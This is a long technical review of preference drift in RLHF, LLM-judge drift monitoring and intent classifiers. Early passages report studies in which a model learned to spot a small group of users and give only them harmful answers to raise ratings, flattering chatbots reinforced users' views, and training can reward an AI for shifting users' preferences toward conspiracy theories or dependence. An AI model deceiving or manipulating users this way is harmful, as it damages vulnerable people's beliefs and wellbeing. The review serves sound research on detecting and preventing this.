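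Experiments that measure more than approval show a similar conflict. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which 2,405 people discussed personal conflicts with an AI. Those who talked to a flattering version became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise, yet they trusted it more and were keener to use it again. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) reports another experiment, in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. People enjoyed the conversation more when the chatbot agreed with them, but felt they learned more when it challenged them. A chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effect as the agreeable one.

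Averages can also hide harm to a small group. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) simulated user populations in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers. The model learned to recognise these users from the conversation and gave harmful answers only to them, which would have raised its average rating. In a real product the group may be even smaller. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of its users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, an A/B test with 10,000 users would include about seven of them.

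Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with Claude had far fewer positive ratings than average when people seemed to have acted on its advice and regretted it, but more than average when people seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings can therefore reveal harm that users notice at the time, but they can also reward harm that users don't recognise.

A developer that trains on approval ratings, such as thumbs-up clicks, needs a check that does not depend on them. Experts could read a random sample of conversations, plus extra conversations on personal topics and from vulnerable groups. The developer could also ask some users weeks later whether they had followed the advice and were glad they had. Those users may still believe something false, so their answers cannot replace the experts' reading. Both methods are slow and raise privacy concerns.

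Such a check can lose its independence if a developer repeatedly chooses the version that scores best on it, because the chosen versions will come to have the faults it misses, as can happen with ratings. Sharma and colleagues found that a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, neither increased nor reduced disempowering answers on prompts designed to elicit them. Adding a reward for users' long-term welfare might help, but the developer would then need another measure, used neither in training nor in choosing between versions, to find out whether it had worked.

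## Preference data that goes out of date, and preferences the system itself changes

A developer has to decide how long to keep training on the judgements it collects from people. Old judgements may reflect preferences that people no longer hold. But if the chatbot itself changed those preferences, the newest judgements may be a worse guide than the old ones.

### How much people's judgements change

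The best evidence of change over many months comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes on pairs of fixed model versions, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. Visitors could pick the better answer, declare a tie or reject both as bad. For the same pair of models, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3% over about five months.

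New visitors explain only part of this. Votes from the same internet address became harsher by 1.90 points a month, although several people can share an address. Newcomers' first votes also became harsher over time. Adjusting for the language, topic and difficulty of the questions hardly changed the trend. But the public data don't include the questions themselves, so the visitors may have become more demanding in ways those categories miss.

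Choices between the two answers were much more stable. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed the same to within about 2 percentage points throughout 2024. It had fallen in 2023, when few people voted. A reward model trained on comparisons would therefore have needed little correction in 2024, at least for ranking chatbots. Some visitors could still have come to prefer shorter answers and others longer ones without affecting how often the stronger model won.

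A model trained on absolute verdicts, such as whether an answer is acceptable, would have become too optimistic. If it still predicted a rejection rate of 15.5% for the 14 pairs, it would have predicted a third too few rejections. Adding 0.50 to its predicted log-odds of rejection would correct the average. Changing the intercept in this way suits this drift because the change affected nearly all the models. When Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change from other models' votes and subtracted it, a model's average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

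Developers need to know how often people contradict themselves before treating a changed answer as a changed preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. They chose the same answer 73.9% of the time if their first preference had been strong, and 58.6% if it had been slight. If each choice departs at random from a person's usual preference, a single answer matches that preference about 85% of the time when it is strong and about 71% when it is slight. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that such inconsistency is typical of annotators, not confined to a careless few.

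In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people, in three to five sessions over about two weeks, to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. When a pair came up again, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. Some repeats came within a single session, so part of this inconsistency cannot be a lasting change of mind. For the least consistent participants, a model trained on one session usually became less accurate over time, which suggests some real drift among them.

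Some evidence also suggests that preferences are stable. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 92% of 530 people said that the instructions they had written about 22 months earlier for how an AI should behave still represented their preferences. But they saw their old answers before deciding. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators don't notice when researchers swap their recorded preferences, so people may endorse an old answer too readily.

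The evidence is strong that visitors to one website became harder to satisfy, but weak that individuals came to prefer different answers. To measure changes in individuals' preferences better, researchers would need to have the same people compare the same two answers again after a year or more.

### Giving old comparisons less weight

If preferences do change, a simple remedy is to rely more on recent comparisons. Son and colleagues start from a dynamic Bradley–Terry model, in which an answer's score depends on the time t:

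P(a preferred to b at time t) = σ(r(a, t) − r(b, t))

They want the scores for the present time, T, but all their labels are older. They therefore fit the present scores to all the labels and give each label a weight that shrinks with age:

loss = −Σ γ^(T−t−1) · log σ(r(chosen, T) − r(rejected, T))

If γ is 1, this is ordinary training. If γ is 0.95, a label from the latest step has a weight of 1, and a label 20 steps old has a weight of 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.38.

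Their method, non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO), uses this loss to train the policy without a separate reward model. Rearranging the earlier formula for the best policy gives the reward that a policy implies:

r(answer) = β · log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)) + constant

The constant cancels when the loss compares two answers to the same prompt, so the developer can fit π directly.

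Suppose that a developer has collected the same number of labels at each of 100 time steps, and that preferences changed at some point:

| Steps since the change | Share of labels from after the change | Their share of the weight at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 93% |
| 35 | 35% | 84% |
| 20 | 20% | 65% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |

The new labels are still a minority after 20 steps but carry most of the weight, whereas after 10 steps the old labels still outweigh them. A smaller γ would make the estimates react faster but also make them noisier. Even with γ = 0.95, the 100 steps of labels are about as informative as 39 steps of equally weighted ones.

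Son and colleagues simulated all the drift in their experiments. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and measured how often it ranked new pairs of answers according to the latest preferences:

| Simulated change | NS-DPO compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Survey opinions move gradually from American to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones | Above 60% correct, against about 55% |
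| Labels switch suddenly from one reward model to another | Up to about 20 points better |
| Labels move gradually from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety | More than 10 points better |
| None | About the same |

NS-DPO gained the most when the switch was recent and reversed most of the labels. When the switch reversed no more than 70% of them, NS-DPO only matched ordinary training. Reversing most of the labels is a harsh kind of drift. In the most extreme version, the two reward models disagreed about every training pair, whereas the choices on Chatbot Arena barely moved in 2024. In the sudden version of the helpfulness and safety experiment, the researchers also calculated γ from the date of the change, which a developer would not know. This may not matter much, because the method worked with a wide range of γ in a small artificial test.

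### When only some preferences change

Weighting labels by age alone also discounts preferences that still hold. A user who starts to want longer answers probably still wants accurate ones. The effect is worst for rare topics. If a developer's 100 comparisons about medicine doses are all 60 steps old, they count for about as much as five new ones at γ = 0.95, even if nobody has changed their mind. Newer labels on other topics can then easily outweigh them.

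Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, propose selective forgetting instead. Their system is a small network that chooses one of four chatbot answers for a user, observes the user's rating and learns from it. If g is the list of an answer's features and A⁻¹ is a matrix that describes what the network has yet to learn, its uncertainty about the answer is

√(gᵀ A⁻¹ g)

Each rating reduces this uncertainty. When a prediction is wrong by more than the user's recent average error, PEARL puts some of it back:

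A⁻¹ ← A⁻¹ + η · error² · g gᵀ

Here η sets the size of the correction. Suppose the only features are length and formality, and an answer is unusual only in its length, so g = (1, 0). The update then adds uncertainty only about length. Because the system favours answers it is uncertain about for users whose ratings it has recently predicted badly, it tries different lengths again but still relies on what it has learned about formality.

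Uniform discounting would increase both uncertainties, so the system would needlessly have to relearn the user's taste in formality. If five of 128 features have changed, uniform discounting adds roughly 25 times as much total uncertainty as selective forgetting does for the same effect on those five. However, real answers seldom differ in only one feature, so PEARL will also add some uncertainty to features that have not changed.

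The researchers tested this on PRISM, the dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers. After the initial training, they inverted all the ratings of some users, so that each one's favourite answer became the worst. The table gives the average rating of the chosen answers on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | No change | Half of users inverted | Three quarters inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 0.554 | 0.542 | 0.537 |
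| Frozen model | 0.664 | 0.541 | 0.480 |
| Keep learning, choose the highest prediction | 0.684 | 0.601 | 0.621 |
| PEARL | 0.681 | 0.641 | 0.667 |

With half the users inverted, the better of two versions of uniform discounting scored 0.614. The frozen model's expected calibration error (ECE), here the gap between predicted and actual ratings, was 0.37 in that case and 0.42 with three quarters inverted. ECE stayed below 0.03 for the methods that kept learning, including the simple one in the third row. Continued learning therefore produced the better calibration, and selective forgetting helped mainly with choosing answers.

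The experiment tests the idea of partial change only loosely. Inverted users kept none of their old preferences, but PEARL's advantage should be greatest when users keep most of them. The methods also went through the same conversations ten times. After the first pass, with half the users inverted, PEARL scored 0.544 and the simple learner 0.541, a difference that could be due to chance. The calibration errors were measured around the tenth pass, when the models had already trained on many of the same ratings. Real users rate an answer once, so a live system would probably recover more slowly.

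Giving a language model the user's full history does not reliably solve the problem either. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested models on simulated histories and found that they failed to infer a changed preference even when given only the relevant conversations.

### When the system changes the preferences

NS-DPO and PEARL both treat the newest preferences as the ones to learn. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, explain why that can go wrong. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

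1. People's evaluations of the same action change over time.
2. An AI system's actions can cause some of these changes.
3. Training rewards the system according to evaluations that people make at some particular time.
4. If people make them after the system has influenced them, the system can earn more by making them easier to satisfy. If they made them earlier, it can earn more by holding them to preferences they would otherwise outgrow.
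5. Training can therefore reward influence that people would object to, even if the developer measures every preference perfectly.

The evidence above supports the first premise, which requires only some change. The second has experimental support, since people who discussed a conflict with a flattering chatbot became more certain that they were right. The third describes how preference training works. The fourth needs the most argument, and Carroll and colleagues support it with a formal model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process.

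In an ordinary Markov decision process, a system takes an action a in a state s, which leads to a new state s′, and a fixed function R scores the result. The dynamic version adds θ, the person's state of mind, which determines the score and can itself change:

probability of what comes next = T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

reward = R_θ(s, a, s′)

In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He would rate the first exposure at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. Over three steps, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If training adds up the ratings Bob gives at the time of each action, the highest-scoring policy over three or more steps is to make him a believer.

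Using only Bob's original preferences would prevent this if he started out as a sceptic. If he was already a believer when the developer measured his preferences, the best policy according to those preferences would keep him one, and would draw him back if he later changed his mind. Retraining might not help, because Bob would still express a believer's preferences. Using original preferences can also lead to changes that the person regrets. In another example, the system encourages Derek to become a poet because that is his greatest ambition. He then hates the life, but the system keeps him in it.

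Chatbot training often scores a single answer, which rules out slow manipulation because the system gains nothing from changing the user's later preferences. But this scoring still rewards immediate influence, such as the flattery in ChatGPT's April 2025 update, and it can hide later harm. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more clicks at first but makes users trust the recommendations less later. A system that plans further ahead would avoid it.

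The argument about incentives uses deliberately tiny examples. It proves that a training objective can favour unwanted influence, but not that training will find a policy that exerts it, or how much real users would change. How much this matters in practice therefore depends on evidence about particular products.

### Three reasons for the same trend

Whether a developer should follow the newest preferences depends on why they changed. For example, a chatbot might either explain how to solve a problem or give the solution. Over a year, the share of comparisons in which a user prefers the explanation could fall from 70% to 30%.

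The user may have learned the subject and no longer need the basics. In that case, the developer is right to follow the user's newest labels, since the old ones would lead the chatbot to explain things the user already knows. But the developer should not discount everyone's old labels for this reason, because other beginners may still want explanations.

Alternatively, the user may now ask for solutions because they can no longer work without them. They would have been dismayed by this at the start. The newest labels still give 30%, so an updated model predicts the user's choices correctly. The chatbot then gives more solutions, which deepens the dependence. As with the repeatedly updated risk score in intensive care, the model can be perfectly calibrated while the person it serves ends up worse off.

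Choices alone are not enough to tell learning from dependence. Keswani and colleagues had a similar difficulty explaining why some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. Those participants may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the influence in a mathematical example can seem desirable when the same mathematics is used to describe a different situation.

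A change in the mix of users can produce a similar trend, as with the short and long answers, and the chatbot may cause that change. Suppose 500 users prefer explanations and 500 prefer solutions, but the chatbot mostly gives solutions, so 300 of the first group leave. The share of users who prefer explanations falls from 50% to 29%. Following the newest labels suits most of the remaining users, but it could drive away the 200 who still prefer explanations. A developer can detect this by tracking the same people over time, because each person's choices will have stayed the same.

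### Whose preferences should count, and from when

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards:

| Preferences that count | Reason to use them | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | They are the one living through it | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Those they have at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores every earlier objection |
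| Those they had at the start | The system cannot raise its score by changing the standard | Can lock in old preferences |
| Those they would have had without the system | Allows for natural change | Gives no credit for helping people improve on that course |
| Those at each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | Prevents manipulation | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Those at the next step only | Leaves no reason for long-term manipulation | Still rewards clickbait |
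| One set that somebody judges to be correct | Gives a clear target | Somebody has to choose it |
| All the preferences the person could come to have | No version of the person is worse off than without the system | May permit nothing |

Son and colleagues describe NS-DPO as closest to two of these. It treats preferences at the time of training as correct, but people who later use the model interact with a system based on their past preferences.

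Under the last standard, the system may act only if every version of the person would prefer its policy to doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues also require that no other permitted policy be better for one version without being worse for another. The standard protects Bob, because the sceptic would object to the conspiracy theories. It may be too strict for therapy or teaching, where people sometimes need to do things they dislike at the time. It can also be too weak. If the learner and the dependent user would both prefer either kind of answer to having no chatbot, the standard doesn't determine which kind to give.

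None of the eight standards works in every case, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single standard could. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change even though they haven't settled the theory. A developer could use different standards for different choices. For the length or layout of an answer, the latest preference is usually good enough, since a mistake does little harm and the user can easily correct it. For advice that could change someone's beliefs or make them dependent, the person's current approval is weaker evidence. The developer could ask users at the start what kind of help they want, then ask again months later and find out the reasons for any change. Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting such reasons because choices don't reveal them.

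To help find out whether the chatbot caused a change in preferences, the developer could run an A/B test for several months and compare how preferences change in each group. If they change equally, the new version probably isn't responsible, but the old version or rival chatbots could still be influencing both groups. The first votes of newcomers to Chatbot Arena also became harsher, which suggests that people's standards can change before they use a particular product.

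## Language models as judges: telling a changed judge from a changed product

Collecting people's judgements is slow, so many developers have a language-model judge score their product's answers every day. If the average score falls from 0.80 to 0.72 in a week, the product may have become worse or the judge may have become harsher. The judge can change when the company that sells access to its model replaces the version without notice, or when someone on the developer's own team edits the scoring prompt. A developer who misidentifies the cause may withdraw a good update or leave a real fault in place.

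Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, call this problem evaluator-replacement ambiguity. Switching to the newest judge doesn't solve it and may not make the scores more accurate. The researchers had successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model judge the same answers, and none of the nine comparisons between consecutive releases showed a reliable gain in accuracy. When they swapped the order of the two answers it was comparing, the latest release still changed 14.7% of its verdicts.

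### Re-scoring answers that never change

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates the two explanations by having the judge regularly re-score a fixed set of old answers. The system works as follows:

1. A cheap judge scores every new answer.
2. A strong judge, which costs eight times as much per call, scores a random 30% of them.
3. After every five new answers, the strong judge also re-scores one item from an anchor set. This is a collection of 200 answers that people scored before monitoring began, and those human labels never change.
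4. One statistical test looks for a fall in the quality of new answers, and another looks for a change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels on the anchors.

If the product gets worse, its new answers get worse, but the anchors stay the same. A change in the anchor scores must therefore come from the judge.

A harsher judge also lowers the scores of new answers, so it can set off both alarms. Li's rule attributes the change in scores to the judge if the anchor alarm sounds first, or if it sounds within a guard window after the product alarm (300 answers in the main version). The rule attributes the change to the product only if the guard window passes without an anchor alarm.

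### Correcting a cheap judge with a few better scores

The test for product quality uses prediction-powered estimation, which combines many cheap scores with a few reliable ones:

estimate = average cheap score on all answers + average of (strong score − cheap score) on the sampled answers

Suppose the cheap judge gives 10,000 answers an average score of 0.82. The strong judge scores 100 of them, and its scores average 0.12 lower than the cheap judge's scores for the same answers. The estimate is 0.82 − 0.12 = 0.70. As long as the 100 answers are a random sample, the estimate is right on average however bad the cheap judge is, because subtracting the average difference removes the cheap judge's bias.

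The cheap judge's scores help only if they rise and fall with the strong judge's. If the strong judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.30 and the differences between the two judges' scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the combined estimate is about as precise as one from four times as many strong-judge scores alone.

In Li's system, the "reliable" scores come from another language model, so only the anchors connect the system to human opinion. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a similar correction in which people supply the reliable labels. One use is estimating how often a language model agrees with human preferences.

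### Accumulating evidence by betting

A dashboard that runs a statistical test after every new score will eventually raise a false alarm. A single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and repeating the test raises that chance. Li applied a common method, a rolling test that compares the latest anchor scores with the baseline, to streams in which nothing changed. It raised a false alarm on 75% of them, as often as running 27 independent tests at the 5% level on each stream would.

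Li's own tests treat monitoring as a series of bets. The test starts with a wealth of 1, bets before each anchor score that the judge has become harsher, and multiplies its wealth by the result:

wealth ← wealth · (1 + λ · (g₀ − g))

Here g is the gap between the judge's score and the human label, rescaled so that 0.5 means they agree, g₀ is the average gap at the start of monitoring, and λ is the size of the bet. A second test with the opposite sign checks whether the judge has become more lenient.

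If the judge has not changed, the bets are fair, and the expected wealth stays at 1. Ville's inequality then guarantees at most a 1 in 100 chance that the wealth ever reaches 100, no matter how often anyone checks. Li's judge scored answers on five criteria, so there were ten such tests, and the chance that any of them ever raised a false alarm was at most 10%.

The following example assumes that the judge originally agreed with people on average, so g₀ is 0.5, and that λ is 1:

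| Anchor | Human label | Judge's score | g | Wealth multiplied by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1.250 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 1.38 |

The judge is now 0.15 too harsh on average. Five anchors are weak evidence of this, but if the pattern continues, the wealth passes 100 at the 71st anchor. At one anchor for every five new answers, reaching the 71st takes 355 new answers.

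A test of this kind would also suit the drift detector for the veterans' kidney injury model, because the detector's false-alarm rate is only approximate. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends sequential alarms more generally for detecting sudden changes in a deployed model's calibration, safety or refusals.

### How often the rule blamed the right cause

Li tested the system on simulated streams of 1,200 answers, drawn from a public dataset of rated chatbot answers, each with a change after the first 300. In one experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced the original strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The new judge was slightly more lenient, by at most 0.07 on any criterion. The system attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs, after a median of 498 answers. On a dataset of text summaries, it did so in 50 of 60 runs and raised no alarm in the other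 10.

This experiment tests detection better than it tests attribution. The product alarm goes off only when scores fall, so a more lenient judge, which raises scores, was unlikely to set it off.

A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it lowered most scores, by up to 0.15, and so could make the product look worse. The number of runs in which the rule blamed the judge depended on the guard window:

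| Guard window | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 answers | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| 150 answers | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| 300 answers | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The rule did better on summaries because the prompt lowered their scores more, so the anchor alarm sounded sooner. In half of all these runs the product had also become worse, but Li still counts "judge" as the right verdict. That is reasonable, because the product alarm is unreliable after the judge has changed. The developer still needs to check the product again once the judge is fixed.

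The system was less good at finding faults in the product. When only the product became worse, it detected this in 41 of 60 runs on chatbot answers and 56 of 60 on summaries.

With too few anchors, the rule can attribute a change in the judge to the product, which can be worse than missing the change. With 50 anchors, one re-scored after every 20 answers, and a short guard window, the rule made this mistake for 48 of 60 artificial changes in the judge. The product alarm sounded about 300 answers before the anchor alarm. With 200 anchors re-scored four times as often, the rule never made this mistake. If a developer has the strong judge score more new answers, they therefore also need to re-score anchors more often or wait longer before attributing a change to the product.

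The main version costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every answer. A version that costs 21% as much missed most of the product's faults.

### Regressions confined to one topic

Li also made the product worse on one topic, creative writing, in a way the cheap judge did not detect. A monitor that pooled all six topics never detected the milder version of this fault, whether the strong judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers. A monitor with a separate test for each topic detected it in about half the runs at 20% and nearly three quarters at 30%.

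More data may not help a pooled monitor, because Li's tests allow falls of up to 0.05. If a sixth of all answers are creative writing and their average score falls by 0.25, the overall average falls by only about 0.04. The pooled monitor would correctly raise no alarm, because the overall fall is within the tolerance, even though one group of users is getting much worse answers.

Running separate tests means that each one needs more evidence to raise an alarm. Five criteria and six topics make 30 tests, so each must reach a wealth of 300 to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 10%. Li kept the anchor test pooled to avoid this higher threshold, but the pooled test is less likely to detect a judge that has changed only on, say, programming questions.

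### What to do with a changed judge

Once the developer knows that the judge has changed, the remedy depends on how its scores have changed. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals:

| Change in the scores | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Most scores move in the same direction | Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by a third of a standard deviation | Recalibrate |
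| The ranking changes | Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones | Re-score old items with the new judge, or keep the old judge |
| The scores stop distinguishing good from bad | Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score | Don't use the new judge |

As with clinical models, recalibration cannot repair the ranking. Even for Qwen, a straight-line correction explained less than 8% of the variation in score changes across proposals. The Mistral case would be easy to miss, because the judge still wrote specific and sensible comments on each proposal and, judging by its average score, had only become more lenient.

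Zhang and Yang propose having the new judge score a set of anchors, which takes about 200 calls in all, before anyone relies on it. The developer first checks whether the scores still separate good work from bad, then whether the ranking has changed, and only then whether a simple correction would be enough.

The anchors estimate the size of the change less reliably. Gemma 4 was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but only 0.11 on other proposals. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the shift was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on other proposals. A developer who corrects the scores should therefore also check the correction on ordinary items.

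### A fixed judge and changing traffic

Anchors cannot show whether an unchanged judge has become less suitable. If a shopping chatbot starts to receive medical questions, the judge may score the new answers inaccurately while its scores on the old anchors stay the same. Anchors also cannot reveal a change in human standards, because their labels are frozen. Visitors to Chatbot Arena became harder to satisfy month by month, so labels from 2023 would have been too generous a year later. If someone had updated the judge to match the stricter visitors, the anchor alarm would have flagged the improvement as a fault. Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time.

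In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that changes in traffic affect the accuracy of fixed judges. They trained judges on older models' answers to mathematics problems, then had them compare answers from newer, stronger models. Every judge was less accurate on these answers. Retraining on the newer answers helped, and the retrained judges still assessed the older answers well. All the judges were also less accurate on questions they had not seen in training.

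"Judge drift" therefore has two meanings. In Li's work, the judge changes while the anchors stay fixed. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use the term for a fixed judge whose agreement with people falls because the conversations it scores have changed. The cause can be covariate shift, concept drift or both.

Kleinkop and colleagues tried to restore agreement by revising the judge's prompt. They used streams of 500 turns from shopping chatbot conversations that people had rated for bias, toxicity and personalisation. After turn 214, the mix of high-rated and low-rated conversations changed abruptly. An automatic system revised the prompt six times, at growing intervals, using the human scores from the stream up to that point.

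The table gives the judge's typical error on a five-point scale for streams that began with low-rated conversations. The percentages show how much smaller the error was than with the original prompt:

| Judge and method of revision | Before the change | Just after it | After the next revision | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, rewriting the scoring rules | 0.37 (58%) | 0.66 (−12%) | 0.69 (11%) | 0.52 (25%) |
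| GPT-5.4 nano, rewriting instructions, then choosing examples | 0.41 (51%) | 0.49 (21%) | 0.51 (26%) | 0.51 (27%) |
| Gemma 4, adding rules and examples | 0.35 (59%) | 0.58 (31%) | 0.52 (46%) | 0.47 (51%) |

In the first and third rows, revision eventually recovered about half of the accuracy lost after the change. The second method lost the least accuracy but recovered none of it. Across all three types of stream, all 12 combinations of judge and method ended up better than the original prompt, but only two beat it by more than they had before the change.

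The revisions also seem to have caused part of the problem. With its original prompt, GPT-5.4 nano's error, as inferred from the figures, fell from about 0.85 to about 0.6 after the change. So the new conversations were easier for the original prompt, but the revised prompts did worse, probably because they fitted the earlier conversations too closely. A developer who revises a judge's prompt should keep the original for comparison, as a hospital should keep a frozen copy of an old risk model.

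In most of the settings tested, revising the prompt whenever recent errors grew too large worked better than revising it on the fixed schedule. For the method that rewrote the scoring rules, the best setting lowered the overall error from 0.53 to 0.47, though it needed more frequent revisions.

All these results depend on ideal feedback. The system immediately received an average of three human annotations for every turn. Real users rate few answers, and their approval can be a poor guide to quality. Kleinkop and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their results are best read as showing what prompt revision can achieve when labels are plentiful.

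### Weekly relabelling at Netflix

Netflix collects fresh human labels every week to check its language-model judges. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company uses three such judges to check short texts that explain why it recommends a film or series. During an online experiment, the judges assessed hundreds of thousands of texts a week. They blocked those that failed and sent the reasons to the model that wrote them so it could try again.

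Each week, people label a sample of about 300 explanations, chosen mainly from newer titles, where Netflix expects the judges to go wrong first. At least three people rate each one, and the majority verdict becomes the label. Netflix then compares the judge with the individual raters:

judge's agreement ≥ raters' average agreement − 2 · standard deviation between raters

Suppose three raters agree with the majority 95%, 90% and 85% of the time. Their average is 90% and their standard deviation is 5 points, so the judge needs at least 80%. The rule allows for weeks when the explanations are hard to judge, but it can become too lenient. If the raters scored 95%, 80% and 65%, the judge would need only 50%. Adding a fixed minimum would prevent a bad judge from passing in a week when the raters were confused.

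If the judge falls below the limit, an automatic process rewrites its scoring rules using the enlarged set of labels. A person must approve the new rules before Netflix uses them, and the company keeps the old ones so it can restore them if needed. The judges stayed within the limit throughout the five-week experiment, so this process has never run on the live service.

In the weekly reading, reviewers also found problems that hardly affected the agreement scores, such as comparisons between stand-up comedy specials that shared the same tags but came from very different cultural contexts. When such a problem recurs, Netflix's writers revise the guidelines for both the raters and the judges. This lets the company change its standards deliberately, which a frozen anchor set does not allow. Older labels may then be out of date and need checking against the new guidelines.

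Fresh labels alone do not show why a judge's agreement with people has fallen. A developer who also had frozen anchors could narrow down the cause:

| Judge's scores on the anchors | Agreement with people on new items | Probable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The judge still works, so a fall in scores points to the product |
| Changed | Worse | The judge has changed for the worse |
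| Unchanged | Worse | The traffic or people's standards have changed |
| Changed | Unchanged or better | The judge has changed without harm on current traffic |

To distinguish new traffic from new standards in the third case, the developer could ask current raters to relabel some of the anchors. If the new labels match the old ones, standards have probably not changed, at least for that kind of answer.

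### How many fresh labels the methods need

Prediction-powered estimation can also work with human labels, but it may reduce the number needed by only a few. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) monitored a small language model that answered test questions. At each step, they used one question with a known correct answer and 15 with answers supplied by another language model. Their system calculates a cautious lower limit for the model's average error since deployment and raises an alarm when this limit exceeds the original error by more than a set tolerance.

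The questions became harder at step 200, and the true average error passed the tolerance at step 280. The system raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 when it used only the known answers, so thousands of extra machine-labelled questions saved about 30 labels. When GPT-4.1 supplied the labels, the alarm came at about step 450. The researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would have delayed the alarm further.

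Deciding whether to release an update can take fewer labels. In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) use bets to decide whether a new version is more accurate, less accurate or about the same, and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In simulations with 3,000 questions and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, they needed 23 to 159 labels when the two versions gave the same answer to 85% of the questions, and 128 to 1,535 when every pair of answers differed. They needed 1,535 labels with the least accurate judge and a true improvement of 7 points, just above the tolerance.

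A standard method that asks people mostly about cases where the judge is unsure needed 6.5 times as many labels on average as Zhou and colleagues' method. If people rarely check the judge's confident verdicts, any confident mistake they find must be given a lot of weight. The test must then keep all its bets small to withstand such a mistake, so evidence accumulates slowly even if the judge never makes one.

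The methods answer different questions, so their label counts are not directly comparable:

| Question | Method | Human or reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Has the judge changed? | Li's anchor set | 200 once, then none until someone refreshes the set |
| Does the judge agree with people on current traffic? | Weekly relabelling by Kong and colleagues | About 300 items a week, with at least three ratings each |
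| How should the judge's prompt change? | Prompt revision by Kleinkop and colleagues | A score for each of 500 turns |
| Has the product's error risen too far? | Risk monitoring by Zhang and colleagues | One per step, about 500 before the alarm |
| Is the new version better? | Sequential test by Zhou and colleagues | 23 to 1,535 in the main simulations |

These numbers are manageable for a large company, but they apply to only one product or one stream of traffic. Checking 20 topics separately could take up to 20 times as many labels. A better judge reduces the number needed, but Zhou and colleagues cite Dorner and colleagues (2025), who found that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, using it to correct the estimate can save at most half of the labels.

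## Classifiers of user intent when the traffic changes

An intent classifier is harder to check than a judge. A developer can check a judge by asking people which answer is better, but only the person who wrote a message knows what it was for, and developers seldom ask. The classifier's errors depend heavily on who is writing and why, and both have changed quickly for chatbots.

### How use has changed

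*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, followed ChatGPT from its launch to July 2025. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total. Early users were disproportionately male, but that gap narrowed sharply. Use also grew faster in poorer countries. These trends have continued. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), people with typically feminine names made up over half of the users whose gender the company could infer. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people over 35 sent a growing share of messages in nearly every country, and that their share rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year in France and Czechia.

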